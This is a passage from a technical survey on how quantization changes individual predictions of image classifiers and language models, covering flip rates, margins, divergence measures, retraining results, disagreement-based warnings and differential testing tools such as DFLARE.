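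The low AUCs nearly all come from DenseNet-121, the network that lost 19 points. Rane also found low AUCs on some newer networks. Before the main experiment, he publicly predicted that margin would reach an AUC of at least 0.85 for every 8-bit version. The prediction held for ResNet-50 (0.90 to 0.97) and DeiT-tiny (0.92 to 0.96) but failed for MobileNetV3, where the AUC went as low as 0.68, and EfficientNet-B0, where it went as low as 0.63. On DeiT-tiny, 84% of the answers that LiteRT changed were on the 10% of images with the smallest margins.

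This is consistent with the margin condition, since large rounding errors can change nearly any answer. Margin is therefore a good guide to which inputs are transitory if the quantized model has kept its accuracy, but a poor one if the model has lost so much accuracy that it needs repair anyway.

As a quick check, Rane took the 200 of 2,000 training images on which the original network had the smallest margins and counted how many of its answers changed after conversion. Converting ResNet-50 with LiteRT changed its answers on 51 of these images, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Ranking the converted networks by their share of changed answers on the 200 small-margin images gave almost exactly the same order as the full test.

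His simpler rule raises an alarm if any of the 200 answers changes. It caught every conversion that changed at least 0.5% of answers in the full test. But all 14 of the 8-bit versions in the table changed at least 2.4% of answers, so the alarm would go off for every one. The number of changed answers is much more useful than the alarm for comparing quantization schemes.

### Confident answers that change

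Even quantized networks that keep their accuracy sometimes disagree with the original on images it classified by a wide margin. At least one quantized ResNet-20 disagreed with the full-precision network on 536 CIFAR-10 photographs, and on 110 of these the full-precision network had given its top class a probability of 80% or more.

Hu and colleagues call a disagreement extreme if its margin is above 0.95. They found 226 on CIFAR-10, 9 on iWildCam, 3 on MNIST and none on IMDb. All came from 8-bit TensorFlow Lite. Hu and colleagues suggest that this conversion moves the decision boundary a long way in some places, and they leave the cause for later work.

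A faulty conversion is another possible cause. The strange alphabetical break is in the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite column for NiN, and NiN may account for many of the extreme cases. If all 226 extreme cases are ordinary test photographs, at most 110 can belong to ResNet-20, because only 110 of its disagreements had a top probability of even 80%, and at least 116 would belong to NiN. A check limited to small margins would miss all of these inputs, so it is worth comparing some confident answers too.

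### Training against the changes

Quantization-aware training was the best of the methods Hu and colleagues tried for making networks more stable. They compared it with standard training, adversarial training (which adds examples altered to fool the network) and Mixup (which trains on blends of two examples and their labels). For each method, they averaged the size of the accuracy change over all the test sets. Quantization-aware training did at least as well as standard training in 10 of 12 comparisons, each for a different combination of dataset and form of quantization.

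The benefit was sometimes large. For ResNet-20 under 8-bit Core ML, the average accuracy change fell from 0.89 points to 0.05. But under 8-bit TensorFlow Lite it rose from 0.20 to 0.77 for the same architecture. Hu and colleagues also report fewer disagreements after quantization-aware training for the TensorFlow Lite versions on shifted data. On the shifted animal photographs and reviews, adversarial training and Mixup reduced disagreements as well. (They couldn't test quantization-aware training on the reviews, because TensorFlow didn't support it for those networks.)

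These comparisons are between a network and its own quantized version, so a training method could make the two agree more closely by producing a worse network. Before quantization, the quantization-aware LeNet-5 was more accurate than the standard one on 12 of the 17 MNIST sets, but the quantization-aware ResNet-20 was more accurate on only 5 of the 20 CIFAR-10 sets. A team should therefore compare quantized accuracy as well as the number of changes.

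Hu and colleagues tested retraining as a remedy. They added all the inputs on which the full-precision and quantized models disagreed to the training data, trained each network for another 5 or 10 passes and quantized it again. The counts below cover ordinary test data and include every input whose prediction changed under at least one form of quantization.

| Network and data | Before retraining | After retraining | Still present | New |
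|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 15 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 540 | 401 | 47 | 354 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 536 | 480 | 100 | 380 |
| ResNet-50, iWildCam | 469 | 462 | 24 | 438 |
| DenseNet-121, iWildCam | 3,834 | 3,324 | 2,230 | 1,094 |

Retraining ResNet-50 removed 445 of its 469 disagreements and created 438 new ones. The removals are weak evidence of improvement because the retraining included those test images. The new disagreements are more informative about images the network hasn't trained on. Additional training changes the scores on every image, so some images that had large margins now have small ones.

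The experiment has no control group that received the same additional training without the disagreements, so it's unclear whether the added images caused the new disagreements or any further training would have. In either case, fixing a list of known transitory inputs is a poor way to reduce their total number. A team that retrains also needs to count transitory inputs again on test images that it kept out of the training data.

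Keeping sensitive parts of the network at full precision, as Frank and Ardis proposed, may help only partly in ordinary networks. In an exploratory test, Rane restored one type of operation at a time to floating point in the ONNX Runtime versions. On ResNet-50, restoring the additions that join parallel paths through the network reversed 61% of the changed answers he tested. Using different calibration images alone had reversed 41%. Restoring a single type of operation did not reverse more than 61% on any of the four networks.

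### What the affected images look like

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet photographs. Some were exemplars for pruning, images on which the most common answer from 30 compressed networks differed from the most common answer from 30 uncompressed ones. The participants did not know which images were exemplars.

| Feature of the image | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
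| Label wrong, or too little information to find it | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects, so that more than one label might fit | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Needs a fine distinction between similar classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract picture, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred, framed, black and white or otherwise altered | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Fine distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, show the largest difference, but poor image quality was no more common among the exemplars. Uncompressed networks got only 39.81% of the exemplars right, compared with 76.75% of all the test images. So about 60% of the exemplars can't be transitory for a typical uncompressed network, because it already gets them wrong. Some of the rest have doubtful labels, so an answer counted as correct before compression may have been wrong.

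Hooker and colleagues also counted exemplars for three forms of quantization. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, and the uncompressed networks averaged 76.68%.

| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Exemplars | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65 | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10 | 2,193 | 144 |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46 | 2,093 | 119 |
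| 30% of weights deleted | 76.46 | 1,819 | 68 |
| 90% of weights deleted | 72.60 | 5,136 | 637 |

The table supports their conclusion that quantization causes less uneven damage than heavy pruning, but it is weak evidence about how many images 8-bit quantization affects. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network, and in Rane's tests it changed at most 0.33% of the answers. Yet 16-bit rounding has 2,019 exemplars here, or 4% of the test set, almost as many as 8-bit quantization. Probably the two groups of 30 came from different training runs, and most of these exemplars reflect ordinary variation between groups. If so, 8-bit quantization added only about 75 to 175 exemplars.

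The numbers of affected classes need a similar adjustment. Hooker and colleagues tested each of the 1,000 classes at the 5% level, so about 50 would be significant by chance. The 58 significant classes for 16-bit rounding are close to that number. The 119 and 144 for 8 bits are clearly higher, so some classes do lose or gain more than the average.

### Losses in single classes

*Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* measures these effects for individual classes, repeating each quantization 50 times with different calibration images. Quantizing MobileNetV2 to 6 bits instead of 8 lowered its average ImageNet accuracy from 72.0% to 70.2%. Among the ten classes listed, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.6% in one and rose from 62.0% to 65.7% in another.

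Each ImageNet class has only 50 test images, so the drop of 8.4 points is about four images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 per class, so its per-class accuracies are more reliable. Going from 6 bits to 4 lowered ResNet-20's average accuracy from 90.66% to 88.01%. Accuracy on class 3 (cats, in the usual numbering) fell from 82.64% to 76.42%, a net loss of about 62 images, while accuracy on class 6 (frogs) rose from 92.14% to 94.19%. One possible reason is that the quantized network predicts some classes more often than before, which raises accuracy on those classes and lowers it on similar ones.

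More calibration data doesn't make accuracy stable on every class. With 1,024 calibration images instead of 32, MobileNetV2's average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points across repetitions, but its accuracy on one class still had a standard deviation of 2.77 points. Giving a class more of the calibration images didn't reliably improve its accuracy either.

A quantization method that raises average accuracy can also lower accuracy on some classes. QDrop, which adjusts the rounding by gradient descent, raised MobileNetV2's average accuracy at 6 bits from 70.2% to 72.1%, but five of the ten listed classes had lower accuracy than with a simple search over scales. One fell from 65.7% to 63.0%. Most of these differences are one image or less out of 50, so they are weak evidence that the better methods are less reliable overall. They do show that a team concerned with one class,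 such as a particular disease, has to measure that class separately.

### Mammograms and a warning without labels

Expert labels for medical images are expensive, and a small clinic may have none for its own patients. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, tested whether comparing the outputs of the full-precision and 8-bit versions of a model could identify unreliable answers without labels. They trained four architectures to classify breast abnormalities in mammograms as malignant or benign, then used PyTorch to fully convert them to 8 bits rather than simulate the conversion.

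Their measure is the cosine similarity between the two versions' probabilities. With p for the full-precision probabilities and q for the quantized ones:

similarity = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

Identical outputs have a similarity of 1. If the full-precision model gives "malignant" a probability of 95% and the quantized model gives it 30%, the similarity is about 0.44. Kotla and Gomez set the warning threshold at 0.8.

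Similarity is an imperfect measure of whether the answer changed. If "malignant" falls from 51% to 49%, the answer changes even though the similarity is above 0.99. A fall from 99% to 55% lowers the similarity to 0.78 without changing the answer. With two classes, only a similarity below about 0.71 guarantees that the answers differ.

Each architecture had three training runs, tested on the same 384 images, which gives 1,152 predictions. The two accuracy columns for predictions below 0.8 are averages of the three runs.

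| Network | Accuracy before and after (%) | Predictions below 0.8 | Right before, below 0.8 (%) | Right after, below 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0 to 66.5 | 123 | 70.1 | 30.7 |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4 to 70.3 | 56 | 76.8 | 22.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5 to 68.5 | 211 | 52.4 | 44.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7 to 65.3 | 114 | 74.5 | 25.5 |

When two versions of a model give different answers to a two-class question, exactly one of them is right. If every answer below 0.8 had changed, the last two columns would add up to 100%. They add up to between 97.0% and 100.8%, so most answers below the threshold probably changed. Across all three runs, the quantized ResNet-50 got 37 of the 123 predictions right. If all 123 answers changed, 86 were transitory and 37 were mistakes that quantization corrected.

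Wide ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy, one point, but had by far the most predictions below the threshold, 211 of 1,152. In that group, the full-precision model was right about half the time and the quantized model slightly less often, so most of the gains and losses cancelled. The kind of error also changed, which accuracy does not measure. The F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, dropped from 65.1 to 51.5 for Wide ResNet-50 and from 61.3 to 23.7 for ViT-B/16.

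Similarity predicted errors better than the quantized model's confidence did. For ResNet-50, the quarter of predictions with the lowest similarity was 30.3 points less accurate than the rest, compared with 17.4 points for the quarter with the lowest confidence. For VGG-16-BN, the gaps were nearly equal, at 20.6 points for similarity and 18.8 for confidence.

The samples are small, though. In one training run, only four VGG-16-BN predictions fell below 0.8, and 94 of the 114 ViT-B/16 predictions below 0.8 came from a single run. Pooling the runs also counts each mammogram three times, so the 1,152 predictions provide less independent evidence than predictions on 1,152 different mammograms would.

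The method requires running both versions on every image, and a clinic that can do this for each patient doesn't need the quantized model. Below the threshold, the full-precision answer was right more often for all four architectures. The comparison makes more sense as a single test before deployment, run on a larger computer with the clinic's own unlabelled images. Kotla and Gomez suggest reporting the share of images below the threshold so that clinicians can decide whether it is acceptable. The clinic could also count the changed answers directly, which needs no labels and would include the close decisions that a threshold of 0.8 leaves out.

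## Counts on language models

Multiple-choice tests avoid the need to judge free-form answers, which a language model can word in many ways. The prompt gives a question and four options labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, but the tester compares only the scores of the four letters and takes the highest as the answer. This makes the model a classifier with four classes and a margin between its first and second choices, so all the earlier counts apply.

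Some benchmarks use whole sentences as answer choices. In HellaSwag, for example, the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each ending, adjusts it for length, and takes the ending with the highest result as the model's answer.

In a multiple-choice question, the class "B" has no fixed meaning, unlike "cat" or "dog", because the same option could appear under a different letter. The input is therefore the whole prompt, including its wording and the order of the options. The same question can be transitory with its options in one order but not in another.

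### Flip rates and transitory shares

Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research made the first broad count in 2024. They tested five Llama 2 and Yi chat models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks, comparing each 16-bit original with up to six quantized versions. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, but the flip rate, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, reached 13.6%.

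The 13.6% is an extreme case. It comes from the smallest Llama model with 8-bit weights and activations, which also had the largest loss on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, at 2.36 points. The least aggressive scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, flipped between 0.3% and 1.4% of MMLU answers.

Dutta and colleagues also report the percentage of right answers and the percentage of wrong answers that changed. The table gives these percentages for MMLU with the 4-bit method from bitsandbytes, a popular quantization library. The last three columns are calculated from their results and give percentages of all questions.

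| Model | 16-bit accuracy | Flip rate | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 47.2 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama2-13b | 53.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama2-70b | 63.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Yi-6b | 63.0 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 23.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
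| Yi-34b | 74.9 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Quantization changed 5.0% of Llama2-70b's right answers. A right answer that changes always becomes wrong, and the model got 63.2% of questions right at full precision, so the transitory share under the simple definition is 5.0% of 63.2%, or 3.2% of all questions. The flip rate of 5.65% and the accuracy gap of 0.78 points give the same result, since half their sum is 3.2%. In the extreme case, the same calculation gives 8.0%.

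A published flip rate is therefore often close to twice the transitory share. The 13.2% for wrong answers includes those that changed to another wrong answer. It corresponds to 4.9% of all questions, and only half of those became right.

Tasks that require a worked solution had more flips. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 4-bit version of Llama2-70b-chat flipped on 18.3% of the problems, although its accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.2%. About 8.7% of the problems were transitory. The same model's flip rate was 4.7% on TriviaQA, where the answers are short facts. A worked solution has many steps, and one changed token early on can change the rest.

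### Why changes in the two directions nearly cancel

Llama2-70b's changes from right to wrong outnumbered its changes from wrong to right by only 1.3 to 1. If rounding changed the same share of right and wrong answers, and each new answer were picked at random from the other options, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. The model gets 63 questions right for every 37 it gets wrong, and only one in three changed wrong answers would become right.

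Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama2-70b's margin averaged 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to overturn, and 4-bit rounding changed them 2.6 times as often as right ones. This difference alone lowers the expected ratio from about 5 to about 1.9.

The rest of the explanation is that changed wrong answers land on the correct option more often than one time in three. Between 43% and 60% of them became right in the table, so Dutta and colleagues' own figures show a much larger effect than the "slightly higher odds than random" they describe. For Llama2-70b the share was 50%, which lowers the expected ratio from 1.9 to the observed 1.3.

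Wrong answers changed more often than right ones in all 25 combinations of model and method. The paper says they change at least twice as often, but that was true in only 16 of the combinations. For Llama2-7b, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.8.

Near-ties explain both effects, as they do for image classifiers. When the correct option and a wrong one are almost equally likely, quantization can swap their ranking, and these swaps correct about as many answers as they spoil.

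Average margins are only a rough guide to how many answers change in each direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, Llama2-7b's average margin was almost the same for right answers (0.042) as for wrong ones (0.039). At 4 bits, 50 answers went from right to wrong and 58 from wrong to right. The average doesn't show how many answers have margins small enough for rounding to change them. Llama2-7b also had more wrong answers than right ones on this test, so more answers could change from wrong to right.

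*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns the margin explanation into a formula for models that choose the better of two responses:

quantized margin = original margin + noise

Let z be the original margin divided by the typical size of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, it has a 16% chance of reversing the choice at z = 1 and a 2.3% chance at z = 2. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of the reversals had z below 2.

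When a judge chooses between two responses, every changed choice is a flip between right and wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of choices, with 94 becoming wrong and 96 becoming right. Accuracy rose by 0.07 points, and the transitory share was about 3.2%. The formula was inaccurate for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, predicting that 23.6% of choices would change when 37.6% did. Many of the extra changes had z between 3 and 5, where bell-curve noise almost never changes a choice, so real rounding errors can evidently have a longer tail.

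### Recent counts and the noise without quantization

The Llama 2 and Yi models date from 2023. Blagojevich and Sunderland give more recent, full counts for the two Clef decision models on 31,275 questions from twelve public tasks. The larger model's 4-bit builds had 436 and 762 right-to-wrong changes (1.4% and 2.4% of the questions). The table gives the counts for the other six builds. Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are formats for the llama.cpp engine, and FP8 and NVFP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that ran in vLLM.

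| Model and build | Changed answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Transitory share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash 9B, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | 0.27% |
| Clef-flash 9B, 8-bit (FP8) | 374 | 193 | 129 | 52 | 0.62% |
| Clef-flash 9B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | 1.69% |
| Clef-flash 9B, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | 2.46% |
| Clef 27B, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | 0.40% |
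| Clef 27B, 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | 0.77% |

These shares are lower than those for the older chat models, but the tasks are different and the Clef models answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. The number of transitory inputs depends on the format as well as the number of bits. FP8 produced about twice as many as Q8_0 on both models.

Some of these changes would have happened without quantization. The originals ran in a third engine, so each build's count includes the effect of changing engines. Moving an unquantized model to another engine changed 67 or 75 answers for Clef-flash, depending on the engine, and 155 or 156 for Clef. Processing eight requests at a time changed 66 and 130. (In the smaller test described earlier, restarting the same program changed between 0 and 22 of 2,400 answers.)

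This noise hardly affects the conclusions about 4-bit builds, which all changed at least six times as many answers as any engine change did. It matters much more at 8 bits. Clef's Q8_0 build changed 264 answers, only 1.7 times as many as the engine change alone, so many of its 126 right-to-wrong changes may not be due to rounding.

Subtracting the noise from the total doesn't isolate the effect of quantization, because two small disturbances can cancel on the same question. On the 2,400-question test, the FP8 version of Clef-flash differed from the original on 51 answers when both ran in vLLM, but on 47 when only the original ran in a different engine.

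Even so, 8-bit quantization had larger effects than Blagojevich and Sunderland had expected. Before analysing the results, they predicted that FP8 would change no more answers than a restart does, and that switching engines would change at least as many as 8-bit quantization. Both predictions were wrong for Clef-flash and, when they repeated the tests, for Clef.

Most changes were on questions where the original model had low confidence. Clef-flash gave its first choice a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and these included all of the Q8_0 changes and 86% of the NVFP4 changes. At 4 bits, a few answers with at least 90% confidence also changed, 11 of 18,125 for Clef-flash and 28 of 19,233 for Clef.

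Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, studied Laya, a much smaller decision model with 421 million parameters. None of its 2,294 answers changed when they reran it at full precision with different batch sizes or a different order of items. The noise between reruns therefore depends on the model as well as the engine.

Their main finding is that 4-bit rounding changes more of Laya's answers on unfamiliar questions. It changed 4.3% of answers on 1,221 synthetic items similar to Laya's training data and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 0.2% and 2.2%, respectively. Laya does little better than guessing on the public questions, so many of the changed answers must have been wrong before rounding. The increase in transitory inputs is therefore probably much smaller than the increase in changed answers.

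A badly chosen setting can matter more than the bit-width. PyTorch's dynamic 8-bit method changed 30% of Laya's decisions, several times as many as rounding the weights to 4 bits in small groups. Nearly all the changes came from one type of layer, and keeping those layers at full precision reduced the share of changed decisions to 2.9%.

### From the distance between outputs to the number of flips

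Developers often describe a quantized language model by how far its output probabilities are from the original's. Felicio asked what such a distance implies about the number of changed answers. The most useful measure turned out to be total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

total variation = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the quantized model gives them 44%, 46% and 10%. The differences are 6, 6 and 0 points, so the total variation, which is half their sum, is 6%. The most likely token also changes, from the first to the second.

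Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with their originals. The alterations included several forms of quantization, deleted weights, removed layers and random noise. Both versions read the same text up to each position, so an early difference couldn't affect later comparisons. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. So when the average total variation is 4%, the most likely token changes at about 4% of positions.

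A simplified case shows why the ratio is near one. Suppose that only two tokens compete at each position, that their margins are spread evenly with a share ρ of positions per unit of margin, and that rounding shifts every margin by a small amount δ, up or down with equal chance. The most likely token changes if the margin is below δ and the shift is downwards, so:

flip rate ≈ ρ × δ / 2

The shift also moves the first token's probability p by about δ × p × (1 − p). Adding this up over all margins from zero upwards gives δ times the total rise in p, which goes from 50% at a tie to 100% at a very large margin. That rise is ½, so:

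average total variation ≈ ρ × δ / 2

Real models differ from this case in two ways. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation. Tokens outside the top two also shift, which lowers the ratio. The two effects roughly cancelled in Felicio's data.

At a single position, the most likely token can change only if the total variation is at least half that token's lead in probability over the next most likely token. This is because the probability it loses and the probability another token gains must together cover the lead, and neither can exceed the total variation. With a lead of 30 percentage points, for example, the most likely token cannot change unless the total variation reaches 15%.

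Published reports usually give the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which is harder to convert into a number of flips. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the shift in the scores, so the number of flips grows with the square root of the divergence. But reports average the divergence over all tokens first, which hides how it is distributed. Suppose one text has 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.01 each, and another has one token with a divergence of 1 and 99 with none. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so we'd expect far fewer flips in the second.

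This makes divergences from different reports risky to compare. Felicio compared pairs of altered copies from different models and texts, where the flip rates differed by at least 10%. In 11% of the pairs, the copy with the lower divergence had changed more tokens. Total variation gave the wrong order in 1%. For copies of the same model on the same text, divergence gave the wrong order in only 0.2% of pairs.

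The one-to-one rule held fairly well on new models. A test with criteria fixed in advance covered 38 quantized versions that either ran on real low-precision software or were released by their developers. Of these, 37 stayed within the expected range, although the typical ratio for one model fell to 0.91 on code. Khan and Tiwari found a ratio of 0.92 for rounded versions of Laya on familiar items. On unfamiliar questions, the ratio across all their compression methods was 1.75, so total variation would have seriously underestimated the changes.

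The rule also gives only the number of changed tokens, and those changes may affect the final answer a little or a lot. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that changed almost the same share of tokens on mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Whether a closer copy is a better one

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether divergence predicts performance in 28 quantized builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, using tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. Across all the builds, lower divergence clearly went with higher scores. The rank correlation between divergence and average score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

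Most of this correlation came from badly damaged builds. Among the 17 Qwen builds closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00, and among the 16 closest Devstral builds it was −0.24, which is not statistically significant. Fourteen variations of the measurement gave the same result.

Nikolić and colleagues chose the cut-off for "closest" as a point below which the correlation was no longer significant, which makes it somewhat suspect. With so few builds and such small differences in score, almost any correlation would be hard to detect. But divergence in this group still correlated with the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, at +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral. It failed to predict the score because the score depends on how many answers became right minus how many became wrong, and that difference is small and erratic when the two numbers are nearly equal.

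When the net loss in accuracy is small, transitory inputs make up about half the flips. A low divergence is therefore better evidence that a build has few transitory inputs than that it will score higher than a similar build.

Divergence did not identify the affected inputs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the typical divergence was only 8% to 22% higher on problems a build failed than on those it passed. Nikolić and colleagues also compared one build with each of five others on the problems that exactly one of the two solved, between 163 and 190 per pair. The build with the lower divergence on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

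Dutta and colleagues argue that a quantized model's closeness to the original matters most when it writes long answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marked out of 10, Llama2-70b fell from 7.43 to 7.02 at 4 bits. Llama2-13b rose from 6.52 to 6.81, a gain they attribute to noise in the marking. The same noise could account for part of the larger model's loss. They also present ten answers that got worse, chosen from about 30 with similar problems, so the examples can't show how common such damage is.

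### Using disagreement between precisions to find errors

Someone who runs a small model at home could keep a second, more heavily rounded copy and treat disagreement between the two as a warning. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this idea on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using 8,398 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and a copy with 3 to 6 bits was run on the same prompt. The warning score was higher when the second copy assigned a lower probability to the 8-bit copy's answer.

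The quantized copies often gave different answers, as one might expect of such small models. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of the questions, although accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 49.5%. The 6-bit copy differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% and scored 0.3 points higher. The 4-bit copy differed on half the questions, and its accuracy fell to 36.8%.

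To be useful, a warning must identify wrong answers better than entropy, which the 8-bit copy's output already provides. Entropy is high when the copy spreads its probability over several options and low when it concentrates on one. Khan and T used half the questions to choose the best rounded copy and score, and the other half to test them. The table gives the AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

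| Warning score | Extra cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | none | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 of an 8-bit run | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after moving the options | one 8-bit run | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The second copy was no better than entropy alone. Combining the two raised the AUC by 0.009 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger, though the larger model's gain could be due to chance. The smaller model's gain was probably real, because it vanished when Khan and T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same benchmark with similar entropy. But it is too small to justify running a second copy.

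Running the 8-bit copy again with every answer option moved one place along worked much better. The resulting warning score was less closely related to entropy, so it added more new information. This run took about a third more compute than running the 6-bit copy.

To check whether rounding has any special value as a test, Khan and T also added random noise to the smaller model's original weights, with the same average squared error as 4-bit rounding. The noisy copies' disagreement had an average AUC of 0.597 over three random draws (range 0.531 to 0.649), compared with 0.550 for the rounded copy, so random noise worked about as well as rounding. They ran this control only at the 4-bit level, where the copy is already badly damaged, and not at the 6-bit level, where disagreement worked best.

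Too much rounding made the warning misleading. The 3-bit copy was close to guessing, so its probabilities differed most from the 8-bit copy's on the questions where the 8-bit copy was most confident. One measure of that difference had an AUC of 0.410, which is worse than chance.

Disagreement between models worked better in the earlier mammogram study, but that study compared the answering model with a more accurate one. Here the answering model is compared with a copy that is usually no more accurate and has low confidence on mostly the same questions.

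### Hidden shifts in answers about pictures

In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied changes too small to alter an answer, but they also reported how many answers changed. They quantized the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also takes images, and asked it 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Quantizing to 4 bits changed 265 answers (2.9%). Because the questions were yes-or-no, each change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Accuracy was 86.07% at 8 bits and 85.92% at 4 bits. If the 16-bit original was as accurate as the 8-bit version, about 139 of the 265 were transitory.

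Quantization shifted the model's scores for the possible answers even when its final answer stayed the same. To measure this, Saha and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of each picture with a fixed average, which removes the information about that particular picture. They then divided the shift from quantization by the shift from this replacement. Suppose the score for "yes" is 4 higher than the score for "no" with the real picture and 2 lower with the average, a shift of 6. If quantization reduces the lead to 3.4, a shift of 0.6, the fraction is 0.6/6, or 0.1.

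The average fraction was 0.009 at 8 bits and 0.076 at 4 bits over the 8,277 questions where removing the picture made a clear difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same pattern more weakly.

The other results don't support the conclusion that a quantized model relies less on the picture. The 4-bit model's scores responded to removing the picture at least as strongly as the original's. Among the 265 changed answers, 42.6% matched the answer the original gave without the picture, almost exactly the 42.7% expected by chance. When Saha and colleagues used a plain grey image instead of the average representation, the fraction was close to zero or negative. The measure shows little more than that scores move before answers change.

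Saha and colleagues then tested whether different questions need extra precision in different parts of the model. The idea resembles the bit-width policies in earlier sections, except that this test varied the precision of weights instead of activations. They divided LLaVA's weights into 57 groups and set them all to 4 bits. For each of 1,024 questions, they raised one group at a time to 8 bits and recorded how much this reduced a loss that combined errors on the correct answer with the shift towards the model's output without the picture.

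Picking the best groups of weights for each question after seeing the results will look good, because some groups will seem to help by chance. Saha and colleagues therefore repeated the selection on two shuffled versions of the results. One shuffled the questions within each group, and the other shuffled the groups within each question. If different questions really depend on different groups, the selection should do better on the real results than on either shuffled version.

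Choosing groups for each question gained less than at least one shuffled version with 5%, 10% and 15% more storage than the 4-bit model. At 10%, the gain was 1.35, compared with 1.66 and 1.23 for the shuffled versions. Three methods trained to choose the precision in advance each chose the same setting for every question.

The precision that individual questions appeared to need was therefore mostly indistinguishable from noise. But the loss in this test counts score shifts on all questions, including the large majority whose answers were never close to changing. The experiment doesn't test a method that uses extra precision only for questions with small margins, which could still prevent some transitory inputs.

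## Searching for transitory inputs and proving their absence

A test set contains only a small sample of the transitory inputs that exist. Differential testing searches for more by altering inputs until the full-precision and quantized models disagree. Verification tries to prove that the two models agree on every input in a given region.

### Altering an image until the models disagree

A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same input and looks for different results. For a quantized classifier, the search starts from a seed image on which both versions agree. It changes the image slightly, runs both versions again, and keeps the change if it seems to bring them closer to disagreement.

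Early tools such as DeepHunter chose how to alter images by monitoring the network's internal states. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, point out that the software for running converted models usually gives access only to the final output. *DiffChaser* (Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that uses only that output. It keeps a pool of altered images, combines them with a genetic algorithm, and favours images for which either version of the model gives its top classes similar probabilities. This is sensible because Hu and colleagues found that disagreements tend to have small margins, but DiffChaser needs thousands of runs to find one disagreement.

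DFLARE, the algorithm that Tian and colleagues propose, alters one image at a time:

1. Pick one of six operations at random. Three add noise and three blur the image.
2. Apply it to the best image so far, which is the seed at the start, and run both models on the result.
3. If the models give different answers, stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the new image's fitness. If it is at least as high as that of the best image, the new image becomes the best.
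5. Choose the next operation, favouring those that have raised the fitness most often, and return to step 2.

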